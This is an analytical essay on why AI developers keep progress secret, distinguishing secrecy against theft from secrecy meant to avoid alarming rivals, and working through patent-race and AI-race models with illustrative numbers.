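# Secrecy against theft and secrecy to avoid alarming rivals in AI development

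## Two reasons to hide progress in AI

Companies and governments that develop advanced artificial intelligence keep part of their progress secret for two reasons. Secrecy against theft means withholding weights, code and methods so that a rival cannot copy them. Secrecy against alarm means withholding how far one has got, because a rival who learns how far ahead the leader is can respond by committing more money, computing power and people to catching up. One closed laboratory can serve both purposes, so people easily confuse the two. But they protect different information, and a measure that helps with one may do nothing for the other, or even undermine it.

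### Weights, insights and capability level

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode the model's core capabilities. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), weights are the end-product of a developer's entire investment, and an adversary who stole them could replicate the model's capabilities without doing the work behind them. With a little further training, the thief could also remove the limits on use that the developer had built in.

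Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make a model better or cheaper to train. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) puts research ideas beside weights as the primary sensitive information in AI, but ideas are harder to lock up. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, find them scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and the expertise of staff, and they note that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. (RAND has extended to insights the five-step scale of protection that it first drew up for weights.)

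A stolen idea is also worth less to the thief than a stolen file. Bostrom (2016) observes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have an effective monopoly for a time even when anybody is free to use it. Spies cannot easily transfer some kinds of knowledge. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a forum essay that draws lessons for AI from Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb programme, gives the example of research taste, the trained sense of which problems are worth working on.

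Capability level is what a developer's best system can do, whether or not the developer has released it. It gives a rival very little to copy, because nobody can learn from a test score how to build a system that would earn the same score. But the score may well change what a rival's backers are willing to spend. Capability level is also partly secret by default. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes how the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in internal use before their public release. The deployment lag is the time between a developer reaching a capability internally and outsiders being able to observe it. During this lag, even a famous company can have a system that almost nobody knows about.

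### What a developer can hide separately

In the comments on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, readers distinguished between keeping a project's achievements secret and keeping its techniques secret. A project can do either or both. The Manhattan Project hid both its existence and its techniques. In an AI race, the techniques could easily be secret while everyone knows which projects exist and roughly how capable they are. Achievements can be divided into existence and capability level, and techniques into methods and weights. A developer can decide separately whether to hide each of these four things.

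| What the developer hides | What a rival gains by finding out | Which reason covers it |
|---|---|---|
| That the project exists | A motive to start or enlarge its own project, and a target for its spies | Mainly alarm, and theft indirectly |
| Capability level | A measure of the gap, and evidence that the result is achievable | Alarm |
| Methods (insights, code, data) | Some of the work already done | Theft |
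| Weights | A working model | Theft |

The table draws sharper distinctions than exist in practice. Capability level has a little copying value, because a rival who learns that something is achievable no longer has to wonder whether to attempt it. American officials disagreed over a version of this in the 1940s. The director of the Manhattan Project wanted to guard the most technical secrets, while his critics thought that knowing the general outlines of the programme would save the Soviet Union time. The amount of computing power behind a training run is also hard to classify, because it is part of the recipe and a rival can infer from it how much the leader thought the result was worth.

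Another commenter asked how, in practice, a developer could honestly and credibly disclose its capabilities while keeping its techniques secret. A developer that guards its methods cannot prove a claim by publishing its code, and a company that is raising money has reasons to exaggerate. Releasing the model would settle the question, but it would also let rivals study the model.

Developers have nonetheless separated achievements from techniques in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the language model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of such models. It also lists GPT-4's scores on more than thirty exams and tests, including a simulated bar exam on which it placed around the top 10% of test takers. OpenAI thus guarded its techniques against theft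 but hid almost nothing to avoid alarming rivals. It had considered the second reason for secrecy, because the safety material attached to the report discusses "acceleration risk" and records forecasters' view that delay and quieter communications would reduce it.

A rival company showed more restraint about achievements that same month. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic explains that it generally does not publish research aimed at making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up AI progress. It also tries to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)". A demonstration without publication does not reveal the method, so fear of copying cannot explain much of that caution. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude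 and the public state of the art had narrowed. Its stated concern is the pace of the whole field, which is broader than the reaction of one named rival, but the mechanism is similar.

How firmly Anthropic held to this is disputed. The Effective Altruism Forum page *What could be more topical on the EAF* includes a critic's accusation that the company led early investors and staff to expect it would not push the frontier, then released models it described as frontier-advancing without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. If the critic is right, this suggests that a company that has to sell its models will lose revenue if it hides their capabilities to avoid alarming rivals. It can keep weights and methods secret and lose few customers, but it can't hide what a model can do without hiding the product from customers.

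### Bostrom's verdicts on kinds of openness

Bostrom gave the fullest early treatment of which information to share. He calls openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree, and goes through the dimensions in turn in the version of his paper published in *Global Policy* in 2017. He judges openness by its effect on the world as a whole, and in particular on whether developers of very advanced AI will manage to control it, rather than by what would profit a given company.

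Bostrom is wary of openness about science and source code, at least in the late stages of development. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data still separate them, and more of them will be close to the leader. In a close race, the leader can't pause without risking its lead. Bostrom gives the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the system works. A team that does this work might be overtaken by a less careful competitor that skips it. He is less worried about early openness, since anything released long before the critical stage would probably have spread anyway. A developer could therefore start open and close later. But Bostrom notes that a policy of openness the developer can reverse is not a credible promise to share the benefits of AI, and that promise was a main argument for openness.

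He thinks openness about data is much like openness about science and code, except that it also raises concerns about users' privacy. Many data sets, he adds, matter only to one application and have substitutes for research. He writes that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it does not lead to too much openness of the other kinds. He also generally welcomes openness about goals, values and governance, because competitors who expect to gain something from a rival's success have less reason to compromise safety to beat it.

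Bostrom gives arguments for and against openness about capabilities. It helps governments and societies prepare, allows better forecasts of risk, and shows a government when it would need to step in if it wanted control of a leading project. But in a footnote he points to a simple model, built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which more transparency about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in expectation, even if it reveals nothing that helps anyone design an AI. The model is relevant here because it separates the harm caused by rivals knowing about progress from the harm caused by their copying it. It is only weak support for hiding progress to avoid alarming rivals, however, because the danger in the model comes from developers neglecting safety when they can see that the race is close, which is not quite the same as a rival raising its budget.

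So Bostrom's case for secrecy rests mostly on the risk of copying, and mostly in the late stages of development. He is undecided about whether the risk of alarming rivals also favors secrecy. He notes that trying to keep something secret sometimes only draws more attention to it, which counts against secrecy meant to avoid alarm. Secrecy can still prevent theft when rivals know about it, but a rival who notices that a laboratory has gone quiet may become alarmed because it seems to have something to hide.

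### The two reasons in one formula

A small calculation helps to show how theft and alarm combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers and not an estimate of any real gap. Let the rival's time to parity with the leader's present level be

T = (W − s) / e

where W is the remaining work, measured in months at the rival's present effort, s is the work that theft saves, and e is the rival's effort as a multiple of today's. Take W = 24, and suppose that theft would save 12 months and that alarm would double effort.

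| | Calm rival (e = 1) | Alarmed rival (e = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No theft (s = 0) | 24 months | 12 months |
| Theft (s = 12) | 12 months | 6 months |

With these numbers, theft alone or alarm alone cuts the lead from 24 months to 12, and both together cut it to 6. Bostrom's six months of safety work would then use up the entire lead, whereas a leader with neither problem would still have 18 months left after doing that work.

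Counted in months, each kind of secrecy is worth less once the other has failed. Stopping theft gains 12 months against a calm rival but 6 against an alarmed one. In general it gains s/e, because a rival working twice as fast would have done the stolen work itself in half the time. Preventing alarm likewise gains 12 months if the leader's security has held and 6 if it has already failed.

Suppose that a security programme stops all theft but is so conspicuous that the rival doubles its effort. The rival then reaches parity in 24/2, or 12 months, the same time it would have taken if the leader had allowed the theft without alarming the rival. The programme lengthens the lead only if it raises the rival's effort by a factor smaller than W/(W − s), which is 2 in this example. If theft would have saved the rival only 6 months, this threshold falls to 24/18, and a one-third rise in effort would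 cancel the benefit.

The formula leaves out several things. It ignores diminishing returns to effort, though doubling the money rarely halves the time. If speed rose only with the square root of effort, alarm alone would leave the rival about 17 months from parity instead of 12, and secrecy against alarm would be worth less. The formula also assumes the leader makes no progress, which fits only a leader that has paused for safety work. And it treats s and e as independent when they probably are not, because a rival who steals a model can run it and see how good it is. According to the espionage essay, spying should increase knowledge of competitors' projects as well as narrow the gap, so one successful theft could move the rival from the top left of the table to the bottom right.

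The real values are unknown. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so no public case supplies a figure for s. For stolen ideas, the size of s depends on where progress comes from, which is disputed. The scaling hypothesis holds that current techniques will eventually produce transformative AI if developers make the networks large enough. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that, to the extent that this is true, stealing abstract ideas about algorithms is unlikely to make much difference. Effort would then count for more, and leaders who worry about leaked ideas should worry more about leaked results. Stolen weights are an exception, because they give the thief the benefit of all the computing power that went into them.

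It is not even clear that e is greater than 1. Secrecy against theft makes sense however rivals would react to the leader's progress, because a thief benefits from what it steals. Secrecy to avoid alarm assumes that a rival who discovers a large lead will speed up, but the rival might instead judge the race lost and cut its spending. If the rival halved its effort, e would be 0.5, the 24 months would become 48, and the leader would have done best to publish its results as widely as it could.

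## Economic models of when a leader hides a breakthrough

Secrecy to avoid alarming rivals is based on the assumption that a rival who learns of a breakthrough will work harder. Economists have studied this in models of research races, mostly between two firms competing for a patent or a new product. In some of these models the rival speeds up, while in others it slows down or shifts the same amount of effort to something else. The response depends largely on how far along the rival is when it learns of the breakthrough, and on how sure it already was that the problem could be solved.

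### A rival that changes direction

In much of the earlier work on patents and secrecy, firms hide discoveries because they fear imitation. In Kim and Poggi's *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (2025), a firm hides a discovery only to stop its rival from responding to it. The model therefore covers secrecy to avoid alarming rivals and leaves out secrecy against theft.

In Kim and Poggi's model, two firms race to develop a product. The first to finish takes a fixed reward Π, and each pays a running cost c until the race ends. A firm can develop the product with the old technology, which succeeds at rate λL. Or it can research a new technology, which it discovers at rate μ, and then develop the product at the faster rate λH. A rate of 0.25 a year means an average wait of four years. Each firm has fixed resources and can move them between the two routes at any time. In the case of Covid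 vaccines, which Kim and Poggi use as an example, viral vectors were the old technology and mRNA was the new one.

The new route is faster on average, even counting the research. But it needs two successes in a row, so it rarely pays off very soon, and a firm that expects the race to end shortly does better with the old technology. To see how shortly, suppose the opponent will finish at a constant rate δ. The firm beats it with probability λL/(λL + δ) on the old route and μ/(μ + δ) × λH/(λH + δ) on the new one. The two are equal when δ takes the value

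λ* = μλH(1/λL − 1/μ − 1/λH)

A firm should use the old technology if its opponent is faster than a threshold, λ*, and do research if its opponent is slower. Running costs don't change this threshold.

If firms can see each other's discoveries, a breakthrough changes the rival's behaviour only when λ* is between λL and λH. In this range, both firms play what Kim and Poggi call the fall-back strategy. They do research until one of them discovers the new technology, and the other then gives up research and develops the product with the old technology. When λ* is above λH, even a leader with the new technology is slow enough that the rival carries on with its research. When λ* is below λL, both firms use the old technology from the start.

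Suppose developers finish at a rate of λL = 0.25 a year with the old technology and λH = 1 with the new one, which they discover at a rate of μ = 0.5. The old route then takes four years on average, and the new one takes three, including the time to discover the technology. The threshold λ* is 0.5 × 1 × (4 − 2 − 1) = 0.5. A leader that has just discovered the new technology finishes at rate 1, which is above the threshold, so a rival that knows about the discovery should fall back on the old technology. Its chance of winning is then 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. A rival that does not know and continues its research must make the discovery before the leader finishes (probability 1/3) and then win an even race (probability 1/2), so its chance is 1/6, or about 0.17.

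| | Rival knows and falls back | Rival does not know and keeps researching |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's chance of winning | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Leader's chance of winning | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Average time until someone finishes | 9.6 months | 10 months |

The rival in the right-hand column isn't naive. It knows that the leader may have made the discovery, and this becomes more likely as time passes. But it also knows that a leader with the new technology would probably have finished by now. With these rates, a rival that has seen nothing puts the chance that the leader has the new technology at 28% after one year and 39% after two, and its estimate never passes 50%. At 50%, the leader's expected pace would be exactly λ*, so the rival never has a reason to fall back. (The example is a boundary case, because Kim and Poggi prove their main result on concealment for λ* strictly above μ. Lowering λL to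 0.24 raises λ* to about 0.58 and satisfies the condition, with nearly the same results.)

So the leader gains about three percentage points by hiding the breakthrough, because the rival wastes time looking for something the leader has already found. The rival's effort, e in the earlier formula, stays at 1 in both columns, and Kim and Poggi leave variable effort to future work. Their model gives a reason to hide progress, but it differs from the one people usually have in mind when they worry about alarming a rival.

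### Why high stakes favour hiding

Kim and Poggi then let the leader patent the new technology and license it to the rival. With the licence, both firms would develop at rate 1, and the race would end after six months on average instead of ten, which saves running costs. The leader can charge the rival everything it gains from the licence. But a patent application is public, and a rival that sees it can refuse the licence and fall back on the old technology. The leader therefore has to set a fee that leaves the rival at least as well off as it would be if it refused.

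In the example, licensing gives the leader an expected 0.80Π − 0.20c, where c is now the cost of a year's work. Hiding the discovery gives it 0.83Π − 0.83c. Hiding is therefore better when the reward exceeds 19 years of running costs (about 24 years if λL is 0.24). For smaller rewards, licensing is better because the costs it saves outweigh the extra chance of winning that hiding gives.

This calculation assumes perfect prior-use protection, which lets a firm keep using a technology it discovered independently and kept secret, even after someone else patents it. Without this protection, a firm that hides its discovery could lose the right to use it. Patenting also becomes more attractive, because it might shut out a rival that has secretly made the same discovery. Kim and Poggi write β for the probability that a prior-use claim succeeds. With λL at 0.24, their formulas imply that both firms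 will patent and license at any stakes if β is below about 0.74. Both will hide their discoveries only if β is above about 0.91 and the reward is large enough. In between, Kim and Poggi expect firms to disclose some of the time.

### When the rival can change its effort

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) lets firms choose how hard to work, so it tests the premise more directly. Each firm needs two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm's effort is the rate at which it makes breakthroughs, and the cost rises with the square of effort, so doubling the rate quadruples the cost.

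He first considers firms that can see each other's progress. A firm with no breakthrough works less hard after its opponent makes one, while a firm that already has one works harder. Solving his equations with values he uses in an illustration (a patent worth 1, a cost parameter of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1) shows the first firm cutting its effort from 0.35 to 0.25 and the second raising its effort from 0.47 to 0.70. This happens because a firm's best effort is proportional to how much it would gain from its next breakthrough. A firm two steps from the patent gains less once its opponent is ahead, because its next breakthrough would only draw it level. A firm one step away would win the patent with its next breakthrough, and it gains more by winning when its opponent is equally close because waiting is then worth much less.

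A leader would therefore want to reveal its breakthrough to a distant rival and hide it from a close one, but it usually can't tell which kind of rival it has. Kocourek assumes that a firm can prove its success without giving away its method. A drug company can publish audited trial results without describing the drug, and SpaceX's launches demonstrate what its rockets can do without revealing how they work. OpenAI similarly published GPT-4's exam scores without disclosing its training method.

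Revealing a breakthrough discourages a rival that has none. But it spurs on a rival that already has a breakthrough or makes one later. It also leaves the leader less informed than its rival, because in Kocourek's model a firm never reveals its own success after the other has done so. Whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks depends on the difficulty of the research, which he defines as αr/v, where α measures the cost of effort, r is the discount rate and v is the value of the patent. Revealing is the better choice when research is hard, because the rival will probably be stuck for a long time. He finds numerically that firms reveal a breakthrough at once if αr/v is above about 0.17 and never reveal it if αr/v is below about 0.11. In between they randomise, each hoping that the other will reveal first.

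These thresholds can be restated as the share of the patent's value that a firm with no competitor could expect to keep after costs when it is two breakthroughs from the patent. Firms in a race would reveal a breakthrough at once if that share were below 26%, and would never reveal it if the share were above 35%.

Difficulty is measured relative to the value of the patent, so a bigger prize makes the research "easier" and favours silence. In Kocourek's model, a bigger prize makes the rival work harder, so the rival is more likely to catch up soon, and the leader doesn't want a close rival to know where it stands. Kim and Poggi also find that high stakes favour hiding, but for a different reason.

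The result that distant rivals slow down depends on the model's assumptions, though. In Kocourek's model, work that doesn't end in a breakthrough does nothing to help later work. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, lets firms build up knowledge and finds that under some conditions the firm that is behind tries to catch up. This is closer to the assumption behind secrecy to avoid alarming rivals. Doraszelski's model also seems closer to AI development, since developers still learn from failed training runs.

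### News that a problem can be solved

Kocourek acknowledges that revealing a breakthrough might also show rivals that a solution exists, but leaves this out. That possibility is the main subject of Choi's *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (1991), in which firms do not know how hard the research is. A rival's success makes the other firm less likely to win, but it is also evidence that the project is easier than it looked. Choi sums up this second effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" Malueg and Tsutsui (1997) find, in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, that firms unsure how hard a problem is become more pessimistic as time passes without success, cut their research and may leave the race.

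Choi assumes that no firm can hide its success. Song and Zhao (2018) drop this assumption in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*. Their race has two stages, each with its own reward. The first stage may be impossible, so a firm that goes long enough without a solution gives up. A firm that solves the first stage early discloses the solution to secure the first reward before its rival finds the same solution. A firm that solves it later keeps quiet, because its rival is close to quitting and disclosure would keep the rival in the race.

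Song and Zhao work out an example in which a solvable first stage takes one unit of time on average, the two rewards add up to 1.2, and firms start 80% confident that the stage is solvable. If research costs 0.8 per unit of time, firms disclose breakthroughs until time 0.10, hide them until 0.29 and then quit, still about 73% confident. If research costs 0.2, they quit at 1.54, when their confidence has fallen to about 18%.

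In this model, disclosure gives the rival the solution itself, so it combines the effects of theft and alarm. But the effect of news of the breakthrough alone can be worked out from the same numbers. A rival that heard the news would learn that the first stage was solvable and that it was behind. It could then expect at most an equal share of the rewards, which makes its research worth 0.6 per unit of time. If research costs 0.2, the rival had been about to quit because its research was worth no more than that. It now expects three times its costs, so it stays in the race. If research costs 0.8, the news makes it quit at once, even if it had planned to continue.

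So the same news can revive a rival's effort on a cheap project it had nearly given up on, and lead another rival to quit an expensive project it was fairly confident about. This suggests that the most dangerous achievement to reveal is the first demonstration that a capability is possible. Once everyone believes it is possible, rivals mostly learn from further demonstrations how far behind they are.

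A leader may also decide what to announce based on how its rival will react. Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, model a leader that announces a pending patent application to influence the follower, in the product market in the short run and in research in the long run. Gill (2008), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, describes a case in which the leader can deter the follower by disclosing nothing, because the follower draws very pessimistic conclusions from the silence.

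### Slowing a rival by giving technology away

A leader can also lower a rival's effort by sharing technology with it. *Some Like It Free* (Pacheco de Almeida and Zemsky, 2012) shows that rivals who expect to receive an innovator's technology for free may wait and imitate it instead of investing in their own research, which reduces the competitive pressure on the innovator.

In the earlier formula, T = (W − s)/e, a leader that gives away ideas accepts a larger s in return for a smaller e. Suppose the rival has 24 months of work left and the leader's ideas save it 6. If the rival's effort stays the same, it catches up in 18 months. If it halves its effort while it waits for the next release, it needs 36. The leader gains time as long as the rival's effort falls by more than a quarter.

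This is the reverse of a security programme that stops theft and alarms the rival. It works only if the rival trusts that the releases will continue, and a rival government that worries about depending on foreign technology may not. Imitators may not want unlimited free technology either. Pacheco de Almeida and Zemsky point out that if imitators can take too much, the innovator has less reason to develop new technology quickly, which eventually leaves less to imitate.

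### What applies to states and AI companies

Patents and licences are the part of these models that applies least well to AI development. A government can't patent a military capability and collect a fee from a rival government that uses it. AI companies can use patents, but patenting a method means publishing it, which a company worried about theft wants to avoid.

In Kim and Poggi's model, the case for hiding a breakthrough is stronger without patents. If the leader can only announce its breakthrough or hide it, then in the worked example announcing gives it 0.80(Π − c) and hiding gives it 0.83(Π − c). Hiding is therefore better whenever the stakes are worth racing for. But the gain is small, and it would disappear if hiding the breakthrough slowed the leader's own work by 15%, because its chance of winning would fall back to 0.80. Secrecy that keeps researchers from talking to each other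 could easily slow the work that much.

In Kim and Poggi's and Kocourek's models, the race ends when one firm finishes and wins a fixed prize, while the other gets nothing. This also fits AI poorly, because several companies sell competing AI models and the one in second place still earns revenue. A distant rival that can make money without winning has less reason to give up, so a leader's success probably discourages rivals less in AI than in a patent race. A contest between states over a decisive military advantage would be closer to winner-takes-all, and in both models, stakes that high make silence the leader's better choice.

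These two models leave out one kind of alarm. Their firms know from the start what the prize is worth, but an AI breakthrough could convince a government that the prize is much larger than it had thought. That government would then have reason to spend more, whether it was close behind or far behind. I think this effect is mostly what people have in mind when they worry about alarming a rival, and neither model provides an estimate of its size.

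In AI, as in the models, the effect of news seems to depend on where the rival stands. A leader may want to advertise its lead if it is certain the lead is long, but it has good reason to keep quiet if a competitor is close. A government that doesn't know how far along its rival is can't tell which policy to choose, and the rival has the same incentives to hide its progress.

Secrecy may also only delay competition. Gans (2026), in *Competitive Exposure and Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, finds that this is true of start-ups that test their products quietly. An AI company that sells its models is in a similar position, because it can hide a capability only until it deploys the model.

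Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Strategic Information Asceticism*, come closest to putting both reasons for secrecy in one model, with separate terms for the probability of a leak and for how strongly the opponent responds. They study people who choose not to gather valuable information because others might obtain it and use it against them. One of their examples is OpenAI, which they say released ChatGPT suddenly, instead of testing it more extensively, to prevent competitive responses. If that is right, fear of alarming rivals can lead a developer to learn less about its own system before releasing it. That could make the system more dangerous for everyone, a danger that models with a shared risk of disaster include but none of these patent-race models does.

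## Models of races that endanger both sides

A hasty rival in a patent race can only take the prize from the leader, but one developing a dangerous technology can also cause a disaster that ruins both sides. The leader may therefore prefer a careful rival close behind it to a careless one further back, and it has to consider the danger created by its own haste. Several formal models of such races differ on whether hiding progress makes the race safer, mainly because developers can respond to each other's conduct in some models but not in others.

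### When developers can see that the race is close

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so caution always slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

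Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to set its own safety below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ to it, while accepting defeat is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity. The second team accepts defeat as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader sets its safety at that level, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a tiny lead wins only by taking almost no precautions.

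If each team knows only its own capability, a team in a two-team race chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), again capped at 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, a leader with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8. If both teams' capabilities became public, the leader could raise its safety to 1 if the rival was at 0.4, but would cut it to 0.2 if the rival was at 1.4. Kocourek's patent race had a similar divide between close and distant rivals, but there the news changed how hard firms worked.

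The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
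| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that information increases the danger, and ignorance is safest in every row. But the safest column requires teams to be ignorant of their own capability, which secrecy towards rivals cannot bring about. The choice between hiding and publishing capabilities is between the last two columns. Compared with hiding them, publication raises the risk in four rows, makes no difference in one and lowers it in one. It lowers the risk when enmity is low and differences in capability are small compared with what a team can gain by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which matters if the teams need an agreement.

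These results depend on some strong assumptions. Capabilities are fixed, so an alarmed team can respond only by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score always wins. A team that learns it is far behind gives up rather than cutting precautions, whereas *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led to unsafe development.

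### How much a small lead decides

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the best performer always wins. Two states race to build a military technology, and each has a performance k, equal to its capability minus its safety investment. The first state wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

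In this formula, e is the mathematical constant and m is what they call decisiveness. A state whose performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 60% of the time when m is 2 and 98% of the time when m is 20. Armstrong's model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

In one model, publishing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. When decisiveness is lower, the race is safer if both states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

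The case for hiding a capability level depends partly on how predictable research is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology iterates on an existing one, and low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. If the scaling hypothesis is right, AI development is probably closer to the first case, which favours hiding results. Publication looks safer if the next big advance depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

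Secrecy can also make a rival overestimate the leader. As Emery-Xu and colleagues note, a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability. They think the American government's uncertainty about Germany's progress is partly why the Manhattan Project put development ahead of safety.

In both models, each side chooses its safety level once, so neither can slow down on condition that the other does, or speed up if the other cheats. Information is therefore only about a rival's capability, not its behaviour. Secrecy looks considerably worse in a model where each side can respond to the other's behaviour.

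### Pacing and the deployment lag

Pacing means developing AI no faster than safety work can keep up, provided the rival does the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for it in September 2026. Later that month, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analysed when two profit-maximising firms would pace without government intervention.

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability, A, is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparation, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate called the hazard. The hazard may rise as the leader moves further above the threshold,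 but in the simplest case it is a constant, λ. A hazard of 0.10 means roughly a 9.5% chance of disaster in each period. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because an existing system stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

Until a disaster ends both firms' profits for good, each firm earns e^(αA₁ − βA₂), where A₁ is its own capability and A₂ is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, the rival's progress lowers it at rate β, and r is the rate at which it discounts the future. If the firms start level on the threshold, the value of each strategy, as a multiple of initial profit, is

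pacing: P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing: R(0) = 1/(r − α + β + λ)

If α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5, r = 0.15 and λ = 0.10, pacing is worth 10 to each firm and racing is worth 6.67. Both firms would rather pace, but they might still race.

Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for the hazard, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 0.05 and 0.15 in this example. Below 0.05, racing is worth more than pacing, and a firm can secure the value of racing whatever its rival does, so neither would keep to a slower pace. Above 0.15, a leader gains by slowing to the threshold for a while even if its rival never slows, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm gains by abandoning alone). Between the cutoffs, pacing and racing are both equilibria, so firms that expect each other to race will do so, although both would be better off pacing.

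So far each firm can see the other's capability at once. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag of L periods, during which a new system is hidden from the rival and produces neither profit nor risk. A firm can now race for L periods while its rival, seeing nothing unusual, continues to pace. Once the rival notices, it races too, but the cheating firm keeps a lead of (1 − g)L. With a constant hazard, cheating is worth

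B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds

The first integral covers the time before the rival notices, and the second covers the race that follows. With the numbers above,

B(L) = 20 − 13.33e^(−0.05L)

With no lag, cheating is worth 6.67, the same as racing openly. Its value rises with the lag and reaches 10, the value of pacing, when e^(−0.05L) = 0.75, or L ≈ 5.75 periods. If the lag is longer, cheating is worth more than pacing, so pacing can't be sustained. At 5.75 periods, a cheating firm would have a lead of about 2.9 units of capability and would earn 78% more than against an equally advanced rival.

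If the hazard is 0.06, B(L) becomes 100 − 90.91e^(−0.01L), and the limit falls to about one period. Repeating the calculation for other hazards gives:

| Hazard per period | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | None |
| 0.06 | 1.0 periods |
| 0.08 | 3.1 periods |
| 0.10 | 5.75 periods |
| 0.12 | 9.6 periods |
| 0.14 | 18.5 periods |
| 0.15 or more | Any lag |

These numbers are illustrative, and a period has no fixed length. If a period is a year, even the limit at a hazard of 0.06 is longer than AI companies usually keep models to themselves, which is a matter of months. If a period is a quarter, that limit is about three months, and an ordinary delay before release could undermine pacing. Secrecy matters most when the danger is moderate. When the danger is very high, a firm does not want to exceed the threshold even if nobody would ever find out.

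In this model, each firm holds back for fear of alarming its rival, which will start racing if it sees a violation. Hiding progress delays that penalty. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an embedded evaluator (an outside organisation that tracks a company's internal research). The rival needs to know only the firm's capability level, so the firm could still guard its weights and methods.

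Transparency makes pacing possible but does not ensure it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every positive lag. Faster safety work can partly replace transparency. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and firms facing a hazard of 0.10 can sustain pacing at any lag. This supports Bostrom's view that developers should share safety techniques even if they keep other things secret.

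The players in the model are firms, and Fudenberg and Koh only suggest in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government might value military superiority in a way their profit formula doesn't capture. But a disaster costs their firms only future profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took account of the harm to everyone else. Their firms also begin the lag with equal capabilities and a shared knowledge of how they got there, whereas governments that disagree about who is ahead would first have to establish where each stands. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a system poses no risk until its developer deploys it, which is doubtful for powerful systems in internal use.

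### How fast news of a pause has to travel

Secrecy can hide restraint as well as cheating. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies how quickly a firm must learn that its rival has stopped. In the model, both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and they can't restart. Progress at the frontier creates the risk of disaster, so the danger ends when both have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. At that level, each firm would stop if its rival did, so either can stop knowing that the other will follow. If a firm learns late that its rival has stopped, it keeps advancing in the meantime, so the rival falls behind and the risk of disaster continues.

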